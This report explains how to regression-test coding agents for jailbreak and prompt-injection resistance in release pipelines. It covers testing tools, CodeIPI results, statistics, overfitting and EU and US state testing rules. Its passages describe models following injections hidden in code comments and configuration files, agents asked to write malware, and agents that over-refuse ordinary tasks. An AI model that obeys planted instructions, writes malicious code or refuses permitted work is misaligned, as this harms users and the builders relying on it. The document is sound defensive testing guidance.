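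Promptfoo can also stop a build by itself. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, the evaluation command ends with exit code 100 if any test fails or if the pass rate is below a limit the team has set, and with code 1 after any other error. A pipeline normally treats every code except zero as a failure, so a team that tolerates a few successful attacks needs to set the limit, or a single successful attack will stop the release. Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, which has an interest in how its own models score, but anyone can still inspect the code.

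**garak**, a scanner from NVIDIA, sends sets of prompts to a model and passes the answers to detectors. Giskard makes a testing tool that can point garak at an agent. Giskard's *Run Garak and DeepTeam Scanners* explains that garak mainly replays a fixed collection of published attacks, which suits comparisons between versions but doesn't find new attacks. garak's threshold option sets how confident a detector must be before an answer counts as a hit. No option sets a maximum attack success rate (ASR) for a release, so the team has to write a script that reads the report and stops the build if the ASR is too high.

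For Microsoft's tool, **PyRIT**, *PyRIT Scanner* lists model endpoints and custom web addresses as targets and recommends the scan command for pipelines. A builder could put an agent behind such an address, but PyRIT would receive only what the address returned, which might leave out the files and commands. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan* describes no threshold for failing a build, so here too a script has to determine whether the build fails.

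**Inspect**, UK AISI's tool, can run Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI in an isolated container and pass their calls to the model under test, as the institute's *Agent Bridge* describes. Inspect has a setting that stops a run after too many errors, but low scores don't count as errors. A script can read the scores from the log and apply the threshold.

By default, Inspect tests a slightly different agent from the one customers use. It drops the agent's own settings for temperature, answer length and reasoning effort, and withholds web search and other tools that run outside the container. Claude Code sends some background work to a smaller model, but Inspect redirects those calls to the main model unless the tester maps them. Testers can reverse each of these defaults, and a builder who wants a result for the shipped product should do so.

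| Tool | Running coding agent | How a bad result stops a build |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Yes | Exit code 100 |
| garak | Through a wrapper such as Giskard's | The team's script reads the report |
| PyRIT | If the agent has a web address | The team's script reads the results |
| Inspect | Yes, in a container | The team's script reads the log |

The tools also define "failure" in opposite ways. In Promptfoo's results, it means that the attack worked, while in PyRIT's, according to the vulnerability tracker DefectDojo, it means that the target refused the attack. A team that moved its threshold script from one tool to the other without changing it would block resistant agents and release weak ones.

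PyRIT can also record an attack's outcome as "undetermined", which a person has to read, or as "error", such as a timeout. An error doesn't show whether the model would have resisted the attack. Promptfoo's example script leaves errors out when it calculates the rate, so if 900 of 1,000 attacks time out, the reported rate is based on the other 100. The release gate should also require a minimum number of completed attacks.

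### Resistance, task completion and false positives

An edit that stops an agent from doing much of anything will also stop most attacks, so a gate needs more than one score. CodeIPI, part of a public collection of tests for Inspect, reports three scores. It measures indirect injection, but the same scoring would work for jailbreaks.

CodeIPI has 45 bug-fixing tasks. In 35 of them, a malicious instruction is hidden in the bug report, a code comment, the project's documentation or a configuration file. The other ten are clean. The test records how many injections the agent resisted, how many of the 45 bugs it fixed, and how many clean tasks it refused (false positives). The table converts the published percentages into counts.

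| Model | Injections resisted | Bugs fixed | Clean tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34 of 35 | 41 of 45 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 of 35 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 30 of 35 | 33 of 45 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 of 35 | 20 of 45 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 of 35 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would get the same result from a gate that checked only resistance, although GPT-4o mini fixed fewer than half of the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 followed 11 of the 35 injections but would still get a perfect score if the gate checked only completed work.

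The false positives help explain a low completion score. GPT-4o mini refused none of the clean tasks, so it probably left bugs unfixed because it lacked the skill. If it had refused half of them, the team would look for an overcautious instruction instead. The low completion score also casts doubt on GPT-4o mini's resistance, since an agent that can't fix a bug may also be unable to carry out a hidden instruction.

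CodeIPI also reports a combined score, the share of tasks in which the agent both resisted the injection and completed the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 88.9%, but Sonnet failed by following injections, while GPT-4.1 mostly failed to fix bugs. Setting separate limits for resistance and completion distinguishes these two kinds of failure.

Ten ordinary bug fixes are a weak test for false refusals because few agents would refuse them. A jailbreak gate should include harmless tasks that look suspicious, such as repairing a company's own virus scanner. CodeIPI's published results come from runs with a defensive instruction in the prompt. A builder whose agent has no such instruction should turn it off in CodeIPI before comparing results.

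### How many attacks a comparison needs

Two runs of the same agent rarely produce the same ASR, so a gate needs a statistical test to distinguish a real rise from chance. The test's significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5%. Its power is the chance of detecting a real change of a given size, usually 80%.

If each version faces *n* independent attacks, and the true ASR rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the required number is approximately

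*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level (counting changes in both directions) and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two results, which is 0.0196 + 0.0475 = 0.0671 for a rise from 2% to 5%. The square of 1.96 + 0.84 is about 7.85, and the squared difference between the two rates is 0.0009, so *n* is about 585 for each version.

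The number of attacks needed depends mostly on the size of the rise in the attack success rate. Detecting a rise from 2% to 10% takes about 135 attacks per version, while detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800. A quick set of 40 attacks has an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the rate goes from 2% to about 21%. The quick set can therefore detect the deletion of an important safety instruction, but it will miss most smaller losses of resistance.

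Suppose a team uses 200 attacks, and the number that succeed rises from 4 to 10. If the two runs used different attacks, the team should compare them as separate samples:

1. Pool the results. Fourteen of 400 attacks succeeded, or 3.5%.
2. Calculate how much the difference between two such runs would vary by chance. The standard error is √(0.035 × 0.965 × 2/200), or 1.84 percentage points.
3. Divide the observed difference by the standard error. Three points divided by 1.84 is 1.63.
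4. Look up the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction. It is about 0.10.

This rise is not significant at the usual 5% level. An exact test, which is more reliable with so few successes, gives a p-value of about 0.17. But the ASR may well have risen from 2% to 5%, since a test of this size would miss such a rise about six times in ten, so a non-significant result should not automatically clear a release. A stricter rule blocks a release unless the test rules out a rise larger than the team will accept. Here the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.6 to 6.6 percentage points, so a team that would accept a rise of at most five points would have to run more attacks.

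Running the same attacks on both versions can make a difference easier to detect. If the four attacks that succeeded against the old version also succeed against the new one, along with six others, only those six results have changed. Under McNemar's test, if changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03, so the difference is significant at the 5% level.

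Pairing helps much less if verdicts change at random. If eight attacks newly succeed and two stop working, the total still rises from 4 to 10, but the exact p-value is 0.11. In the best case, when a new version keeps every old failure and adds new ones, about 260 prompts are enough to detect a rise in the attack success rate from 2% to 5%. If the failures fall on unrelated prompts each time, the team still needs nearly 600 prompts.

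Results from a small test set can easily mislead, as CodeIPI shows. Resistance rose by 20 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.6, which UK AISI describes as a dramatic improvement. However, Sonnet 4.6 followed one injection in the documentation and one in a configuration file, while Sonnet 4 had resisted every injection of those two kinds. McNemar's test gives a p-value between 0.07 and 0.12, depending on how the remaining failures overlap. The improvement is probably real, but 35 tasks are too few to establish it at the usual standard of significance. A gate that checked only the total would also have missed the two new failures.

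### More runs of a prompt or more prompts

A team that needs 600 results could send 600 prompts once each or 60 prompts ten times each. The two options cost about the same but measure different things.

Suppose 90% of possible attack prompts never work on an agent and the other 10% work half the time. The true ASR is 5%. The uncertainty in a test with *m* prompts and *k* runs of each is

standard error = √(*B*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*)).

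*B* is the variance between prompts, here 0.0225, and *W* is the average variance between runs of one prompt, here 0.025. With 100 prompts and one run of each, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Ten runs of each prompt lower it only to 1.6 points, because repetition doesn't reduce the error that comes from which 100 prompts the team chose. Running 1,000 different prompts once each takes the same number of runs and lowers it to 0.7 points.

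Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two versions on the same prompts. The choice of prompts then affects both versions equally and cancels out of the difference, so with 100 prompts the standard error of the change falls from 2.2 points with one run to 0.7 with ten. But the comparison covers only those 100 prompts, so it won't detect a change that weakens the agent against another kind of attack, however many times the team repeats the set.

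Repetition is also the right way to check a single suspicious prompt. If an attack works once on the new version, the team can run it 20 times on each version. If it then succeeds once on the old version and nine times on the new one, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The tools summarise repeated runs differently. Inspect averages each task's runs, then averages across tasks, as UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains. This stops a task with extra runs from counting more than the others. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* also covers clustered standard errors, which account for related results within a group and suit ten runs of the same prompt.

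garak reports both the share of all answers that were hits and a figure called hit@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers to a prompt is a hit. If a prompt received *n* answers and *c* were hits, the standard estimate is

hit@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. With ten answers, two hits and *k* = 5, hit@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, although only 20% of the answers were hits. garak's *Reporting* argues that the share of hits understates the risk from an attacker who can retry. For comparing versions, the team has to keep *k* the same. garak always reports hit@*k* for the full number of answers, so raising that number from five to ten changes the reported figure from hit@5 to hit@10, which will usually be higher for the same model.

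Garak's *FAQ* does not claim that the tool's scores are scientifically valid, and it warns against comparing scores between different kinds of attack. A team can still compare results for the same attack across versions, but it should use the plain rates, because garak's relative scores depend on how a reference group of other models performed. When that group changes, a model's relative score can change even if its answers stay the same.

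### Thresholds and false alarms

Promptfoo's examples include three gates: a maximum ASR of 15%, a minimum pass rate of 95%, and no failures. According to Promptfoo, the limit depends on the application and on how much risk the team accepts, so a builder can't simply adopt one of the three as a standard.

A fixed limit of 15% would let an agent's ASR rise from 2% to 14% without a warning. A gate that only compares each version with the previous one can miss small increases that add up. If each of six releases raises the ASR by half a percentage point, it goes from 2% to 5%, yet detecting just the first increase would take about 14,000 attacks per version. A team can avoid both problems by setting an absolute limit and also comparing each version with an older baseline kept for several releases.

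The example gate from the start, which stops a release if more than 3% of 500 attempts succeed, does fairly well on this measure. If the attempts are independent, it stops about 5% of releases when the true ASR is 2%, and about 98% when it is 5%. It needs fewer attacks than the earlier formula requires because it compares the new version with a fixed number instead of a second estimated rate. But it doesn't show whether an agent at 2.9% has become worse.

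Zero tolerance is hard to maintain. Suppose the set contains 100 old attacks that the team has fixed, and each still works 1% of the time. At least one will succeed in 63% of runs, so the gate would block most releases even if the agent had not changed. Giskard's *Run the Scan in CI* warns that a language-model judge's verdict can change between runs, and that a single new failure may not be a regression.

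Testing many categories separately also produces false alarms. If a team checks 20 independent categories of attack at the 5% significance level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A nightly test of a single category would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

The usual correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 categories, each one needs a probability below 0.0025. Under McNemar's test, a category with no new passes then needs ten new failures instead of six, so real regressions are harder to detect.

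A second run is often a better remedy. The pipeline retests any category that raises an alarm, using new answers from both versions, and stops the release only if the second test also raises an alarm. Each category then has a false alarm rate of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which gives about a 5% chance of stopping a good release across 20 categories. A real regression also has to be detected twice, so the test set needs to be large enough that each run rarely misses one. The team should decide on the rule beforehand, because repeating a failed test until it passes would eventually let almost any release through.

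### Reviewing a failure

After a confirmed alarm, someone has to find out what failed. Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Coding Agents* recommends sorting failures into four groups:

- **The model.** The limits around the agent worked, but the model chose the unsafe action. The model's developer can retrain it. A builder who rents it can change the snapshot or the system prompt.
- **The scaffold.** The agent reached something that the isolation or permissions should have blocked. The builder can remove stray passwords or restrict network access.
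- **The records.** The agent may have misbehaved, but the test did not save enough commands or files to show it.
- **Contamination.** The evidence came from an earlier test in the same folder, so the team should repeat the attack in a fresh copy.

Contamination is a particular risk with coding agents because they change the project they work on. If an agent writes half of a malicious program during one test and the next test starts in the same folder, the agent may finish the program. The earlier experiments on unfinished malware suggest that this would raise the second test's ASR.

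Promptfoo also distinguishes an agent that says it will do something harmful from one that does it. If an agent says it will read a password file but the record shows no command that opened it, the reviewer should investigate but not count it as a completed attack. This distinction suits tests of secrets and permissions better than tests for malware, because an agent asked for a malicious program does the harm by writing the code, whether or not it runs it.

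A sudden fall in the ASR is also worth reviewing. The agent may have improved, but the test may also have lost its connection to the tools, or the model may have started refusing ordinary work.

### What repeated runs cost

Promptfoo estimates that having an agent audit code for security flaws costs $0.10 to $0.30 and takes 30 to 120 seconds. At those rates, running 585 attacks on a new version would cost $59 to $176. The run would take 5 to 20 hours if the attacks ran one at a time, or 15 minutes to an hour if 20 ran at once. Repeating it every night would cost about $21,000 to $64,000 a year. Real attacks may cost more, since an agent that agrees to build a whole malicious project can work for a hundred steps.

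A set of 40 attacks would cost $4 to $12 per run. A team with 20 relevant changes a day would spend $80 to $240 daily, about as much as on the nightly run. The small set is therefore cheap only if the pipeline skips changes that can't affect the agent's behaviour.

Stopping a test once its result is certain saves money without weakening the test. If the gate allows 15 successes in 500 attacks, a run can end at the sixteenth success. A run that looks good after 100 attacks can't end there, because the remaining 400 could still push it over the limit.

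The price of a run depends heavily on how much the agent reads. In Promptfoo's example security audit, Codex used about a million tokens on a project of two short files because it loads its long instructions each time.

### Adding new attacks

When testers or outside researchers find an attack that works, the team normally fixes the weakness and keeps the attack as a permanent test. Braintrust's *LLM red teaming* (2026) recommends storing each confirmed attack with a label and a scorer that detects the failure, and blocking any change that makes a safety-critical attack work again. Braintrust sells evaluation software, but programmers use the same practice for ordinary bugs. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, from the makers of an open-source agent toolkit, gives similar advice and adds that a run in which no attack succeeds does not prove the system is safe.

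The new attacks should be scored separately from the existing ones. Suppose an agent fails 4 of 200 attacks, and the team adds 20 attacks that are known to work on it. The ASR jumps from 2% to 11% with no change to the agent. After the team fixes those 20, the ASR falls again, which looks like a large improvement even though the agent may have improved only on the attacks the team worked on. Adding a harmless task that resembles each new attack also helps, because a crude fix then shows up as a false refusal.

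Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy* describes a feature that automatically finds attacks that worked earlier on the same target, combines them with new ones and keeps the most relevant. In one example, it keeps five from the combined list, so it may drop some old attacks. The feature looks up old attacks by the target's label and reads only a local database, so a CI server that starts from a clean machine each time would have no history unless the team saved it. Teams that want a permanent record should store the attacks with the agent's source code, as Giskard recommends for its generated test sets.

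An attack that worked once may fail on a retry even if nothing has changed, so the team has to run each attack several times both before and after a fix to measure the fix fairly.

### Overfitting to the fixed set

The more often a team uses a fixed set of attacks to guide its work, the less reliably the score predicts results on other attacks. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a system prompt, all with a true ASR of 5%, and tries each on 100 attacks. If the results are independent, the lowest measured ASR will be 1% or less more than half the time. The team would naturally choose that version and report the low figure, but its ASR on new attacks would still average 5%.

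Overfitting can also happen one fix at a time. After an attack that uses a fictional story succeeds, a programmer might add an instruction to refuse that story. The original attack stops working, but an attacker who changes the story's setting still gets through.

One remedy is a hidden set of prompts that the people who edit the agent never see. A separate person or team runs it before major releases and reports only the overall result and perhaps the broad category of any failure. Comparing the agent's scores on the hidden and open sets shows whether an improvement extends beyond the open prompts, if both sets are large enough.

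Even a hidden test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the team submits ten versions and releases the one with the best hidden score, it has started to fit the agent to that set too. Limiting how often the team can use the set slows this overfitting.

The other remedy is to renew the prompts. Promptfoo suggests running the existing tests daily and generating new ones every week or month. A new set will be easier or harder than the old one, so the team can't compare the new set's ASR with the stored baseline. It should first run the new set on the version already in use. If that version scores 4% on the old set and 9% on the new one, the new set is harder. If the next version also scores 9% on the new set, there is no sign that the agent has become worse.

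A team can replace a quarter of the hidden prompts at each renewal and track results on the rest separately, since replacing them all at once would make long-term comparisons impossible. Prompts that leave the hidden set can move to the daily set, where the programmers can read them and study the failures.

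## How often testing is required and how often it is reported

A team that tests its agent with attacks every night does so voluntarily. EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with attacks but doesn't set how often. California requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model but lets them choose the tests. Neither rule applies to a company that only pays for access to a model and builds an agent on it.

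### The EU's duty to attack the model

One clause of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (*Article 55*, in the copy of the Act hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit). The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026.

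The clause doesn't specify a testing frequency or mention jailbreaks. Those details are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Most of the developers concerned have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

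The Code has two levels of testing. For the lighter level, signatories run evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify. A trigger could be a date, a stage of training or the point when more users get access. Signatories could choose a monthly jailbreak test or evaluations unrelated to jailbreaks.

The second level is a full assessment, which a signatory must complete before releasing a model. It must do another when it has reason to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because of further training, new tools or a serious incident with a similar model. If the signatory is making the change, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the new version.

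The full assessment explicitly requires the company to test how well its safety measures withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. The more its argument depends on those measures, the more thorough the testing must be. A developer would need little jailbreak testing for the risk of a serious cyberattack if its model couldn't help with one even when it complied, but much more if the model could help and the developer relied on refusals and filters to prevent it.

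Every signatory of the Code has to assess four large-scale risks: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks, and mass manipulation. A request for a simple keylogger is probably too minor to fall under any of these. A developer could therefore satisfy the Code without running most of the malicious-code prompt sets that researchers use to test coding models.

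The chapter applies to models, not to the systems built on them, but some of its requirements concern agents. In a full assessment, the company must give the model the kind of scaffold and tools it expects customers to use. A signatory that sells its own coding agent must also monitor the model inside that agent after release. This monitoring can consist of collecting user feedback, paying bug bounties or watching public code for malware, so it doesn't have to include repeating an attack test.

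### A report every six months

For its most capable models, a signatory must send an updated report at least every six months to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. This is the closest thing in the Code to a fixed testing interval, but a new report doesn't always require a new jailbreak test. A signatory's year might go like this:

1. In January, the company runs jailbreak tests as part of its full assessment and releases the model.
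2. In March, it relaxes a filter to reduce false alarms. If this materially weakens its argument for the model's safety, it must complete a new full assessment first. If it judges the change to be minor, it can go ahead without one.
3. In July, six months have passed. If the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools are the same as in January, the company owes no report. If they have changed, it must send one, but it can reuse any part of the January assessment that is still appropriate.

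The company could rely on its January jailbreak results for a year or more without breaking the Code, provided its judgements were reasonable. The judgement most open to error is that nothing has changed, because a model can begin to refuse fewer harmful requests while its ordinary answers stay as good. This happened with some compressed copies.

A related exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. Capability benchmarks wouldn't show that a model now refuses fewer harmful requests, and a company that hasn't repeated its jailbreak tests may not know this has happened. The Code requires a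 safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, so a careful company might repeat the tests anyway.

Outside evaluators could fill some of the gaps. Unless a model qualifies for the same exemption, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators can test whenever they like. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission, which helps keep private test sets useful.

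The company can normally delay publishing the findings by at most 30 business days, or about six weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two months after Opus 5, so delayed findings could appear shortly before the next model replaces the one they describe.

### State laws in the US

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it took effect on January 1, 2026. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets these requirements.

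The section that sets out these duties doesn't mention jailbreaks or adversarial testing. The developer summarises whatever assessments it carried out under its own safety framework. It also decides what counts as a substantial modification, although it has to explain in the framework how it decides. Fable 5.1 was a minor release by its version number, but Franco found that attacks on it succeeded about three times as often as attacks on Fable 5. A developer that judged modifications by version number could have released such a model without a new report.

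The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow for coding agents. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If a person jailbreaks a coding agent to get ransomware and then uses the ransomware themselves, the case doesn't clearly fit any of these descriptions. The EU Code is broader because its definition of cyber risk includes making sophisticated attacks much easier for people to carry out.

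New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California, New York will require a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies that only build on other developers' models are exempt. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers must update their safety frameworks every year, or sooner after a material modification.

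Illinois has added an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent. The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and starts on January 1, 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the framework duty also starts on that date. The bill also requires transparency reports before the release of new or substantially modified models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

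The Illinois audit checks compliance. If a developer's framework promises a jailbreak test before each release, an auditor could ask for evidence that the test took place. The auditor would not necessarily attack the model. If a company tested only once, in January, the auditor on an annual visit would see only the January result.

| Rule | Status | What triggers a test or report | Regular interval |
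|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 | The testing clause sets no trigger | None in the clause |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Release of a model, or a material change | Model report every six months, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Framework review every year |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Framework update every year |
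| Illinois SB 315 | From January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Framework update and outside audit every year |

California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model. The requirement mainly concerns what a model might do inside the company, such as getting around the staff's oversight. A developer could file these summaries for a year without trying any new jailbreaks.

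### Changes that fall outside the rules

Most changes an agent builder makes trigger no testing duty under these rules. A builder that rents a model can delete a safety instruction from the system prompt, add a tool or loosen the permission defaults without reporting it. California's definition of a frontier developer covers only those who have used, or plan to use, the required computing power themselves. A builder that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples uses far less. Yet Hahm and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless examples made agents carry out risky tasks more often.

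California's legislators drew the line there with the stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a small team could hardly afford the kind of assessment that the EU Code describes. But the law therefore covers the developer that trained the model's refusals and not the builder whose scaffold may undo them. Customers who want the finished agent tested have to ask its builder for the results or write a testing requirement into the contract.

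The EU Code includes new tools among its examples of changes that can call for a new assessment of a model. This affects developers that make both the model and the agent. If Anthropic gave Claude Code a tool that materially increased what a malicious user could do with it, the company might have to reassess the model before release, even if the weights stayed the same. Anthropic would have no such duty if a separate company added a new tool to an agent running on Claude.

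### Promises that the law can enforce

Several developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google's is the Frontier Safety Framework. California's law now requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind and comply with it. If a developer promises a jailbreak test every quarter in its framework and skips one, it breaks the law and may face a civil penalty.

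This could make testing more regular, because a company can no longer drop a promised test quietly. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less, because a developer that promises to test "when appropriate" is much harder to catch in a violation than one that promises to test every 90 days.

The law sets no minimum for how often a developer must promise to test, and it only mildly discourages a developer from later promising less frequent tests. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see when a quarterly test becomes an occasional one.

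Many framework documents also cover risk reports, which are easy to mistake for tests. In a risk report, a company gathers its existing evidence and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The jailbreak results in the report may be new or may date from the model's release. Readers need the date of each test, the exact model snapshot and the version of the safeguards to tell which.

### What the public can see

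Most published tests of Claude Code from the second half of 2026 accompanied Anthropic's model releases. The company reported tests of the agent with malicious requests in its system cards for Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. In August, it published injection tests by Trajectory Labs when it changed the product to make auto mode the default.

Coding agents can change much more often than that. If an agent's builder released three updates a week, 24 versions would appear in the eight weeks between two system cards. A customer who installed the last one would have a published result for the model but perhaps none for that version of the scaffold.

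Developers and builders may well test these intermediate versions privately. A company that runs attacks in its release pipeline every night has little reason to publish every result, and detailed results could help attackers. The lack of a published test is therefore weak evidence that nobody ran one. But a customer can't rely on a private test without knowing which attacks the company used and how many succeeded.

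Regulators are supposed to see more than the public does. Under the EU Code, the report to the AI Office must contain all relevant evaluation results, an explanation of the scoring, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The company publishes only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. California lets developers redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and keeps the internal-use summaries confidential.

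Five samples would give the AI Office a rough check on the judge. Five random samples would include at least one mistake 67% of the time if the judge got 20% of its verdicts wrong, but only 23% of the time if it got 5% wrong. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

### Calendar, change or continuous testing

A team that isn't bound by any of these rules still has to decide whether to test on fixed dates, after each material change, or continuously.

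The main advantage of testing on a fixed calendar is that outsiders can check whether the schedule was followed. An auditor can see whether a test took place in July without having to judge whether a change in June was important. Scheduled tests also cover events the team didn't cause, such as an unannounced change by the model's host or a new jailbreak that works on an unchanged agent.

The cost is delay. If a test takes place every *T* days and detects a regression with probability *p* each time, independently, then a regression that arrives at a random moment goes unnoticed for an average of

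*T* × (1/*p* − 1/2) days.

If a model is tested every six months and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a regression in jailbreak resistance, the regression goes undetected for about 137 days on average. Even with a perfect test, the average would be three months. By then, the developer may already have replaced the model.

Testing after each material change avoids most of this delay, because the team runs the test before users get the new version. It also helps to identify the cause, since the team knows what it just changed. Deciding which changes are material is difficult, because a one-line edit to a system prompt can look routine and the person deciding is often the one who wants to release the product.

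Change-based testing also misses newly published jailbreaks, which may make a previously resistant agent easy to break without any change to its code. The EU Code partly allows for this, because better testing methods or incidents with similar models can be grounds for a new assessment. A builder that sets its own schedule would need a similar rule, such as trying every new class of jailbreak within a week of its publication.

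Full assessments are too slow for frequent changes. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluation methods. A developer that made a material change every month would spend about 240 business days a year on assessments, or nearly every working day. Automated tests are therefore the only practical option for most edits.

Continuous testing shortens the delay even when each test is weak. By the same formula, a nightly test with a 10% chance of detecting a small regression would take nine or ten days on average to detect it. But repeated runs won't detect the regression if the test set contains no attack of the kind that has started to work.

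A single alarm from such a weak test is also poor evidence of a regression. With a 5% false alarm rate, the test would raise an alarm about once every 20 nights before the regression and once every 10 nights after it, so the team would need a larger test to confirm each alarm.

At Promptfoo's estimated prices, a nightly run of 585 attacks costs about $21,000 to $64,000 a year. Running the same set after each of 50 material changes would cost about $2,900 to $8,800, and running it every six months would cost $117 to $351. These figures exclude the cost of staff to read the results. Paying experts to look for new attacks would cost far more.

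The most useful testing schedule depends largely on who can change the agent. A builder that runs its own copy of an open-weight model controls almost every change, so it can catch most regressions by testing after each edit and needs scheduled tests mainly for new attacks. A builder that uses a hosted model under a name with no version date lacks that control and depends more on scheduled tests of the live product.
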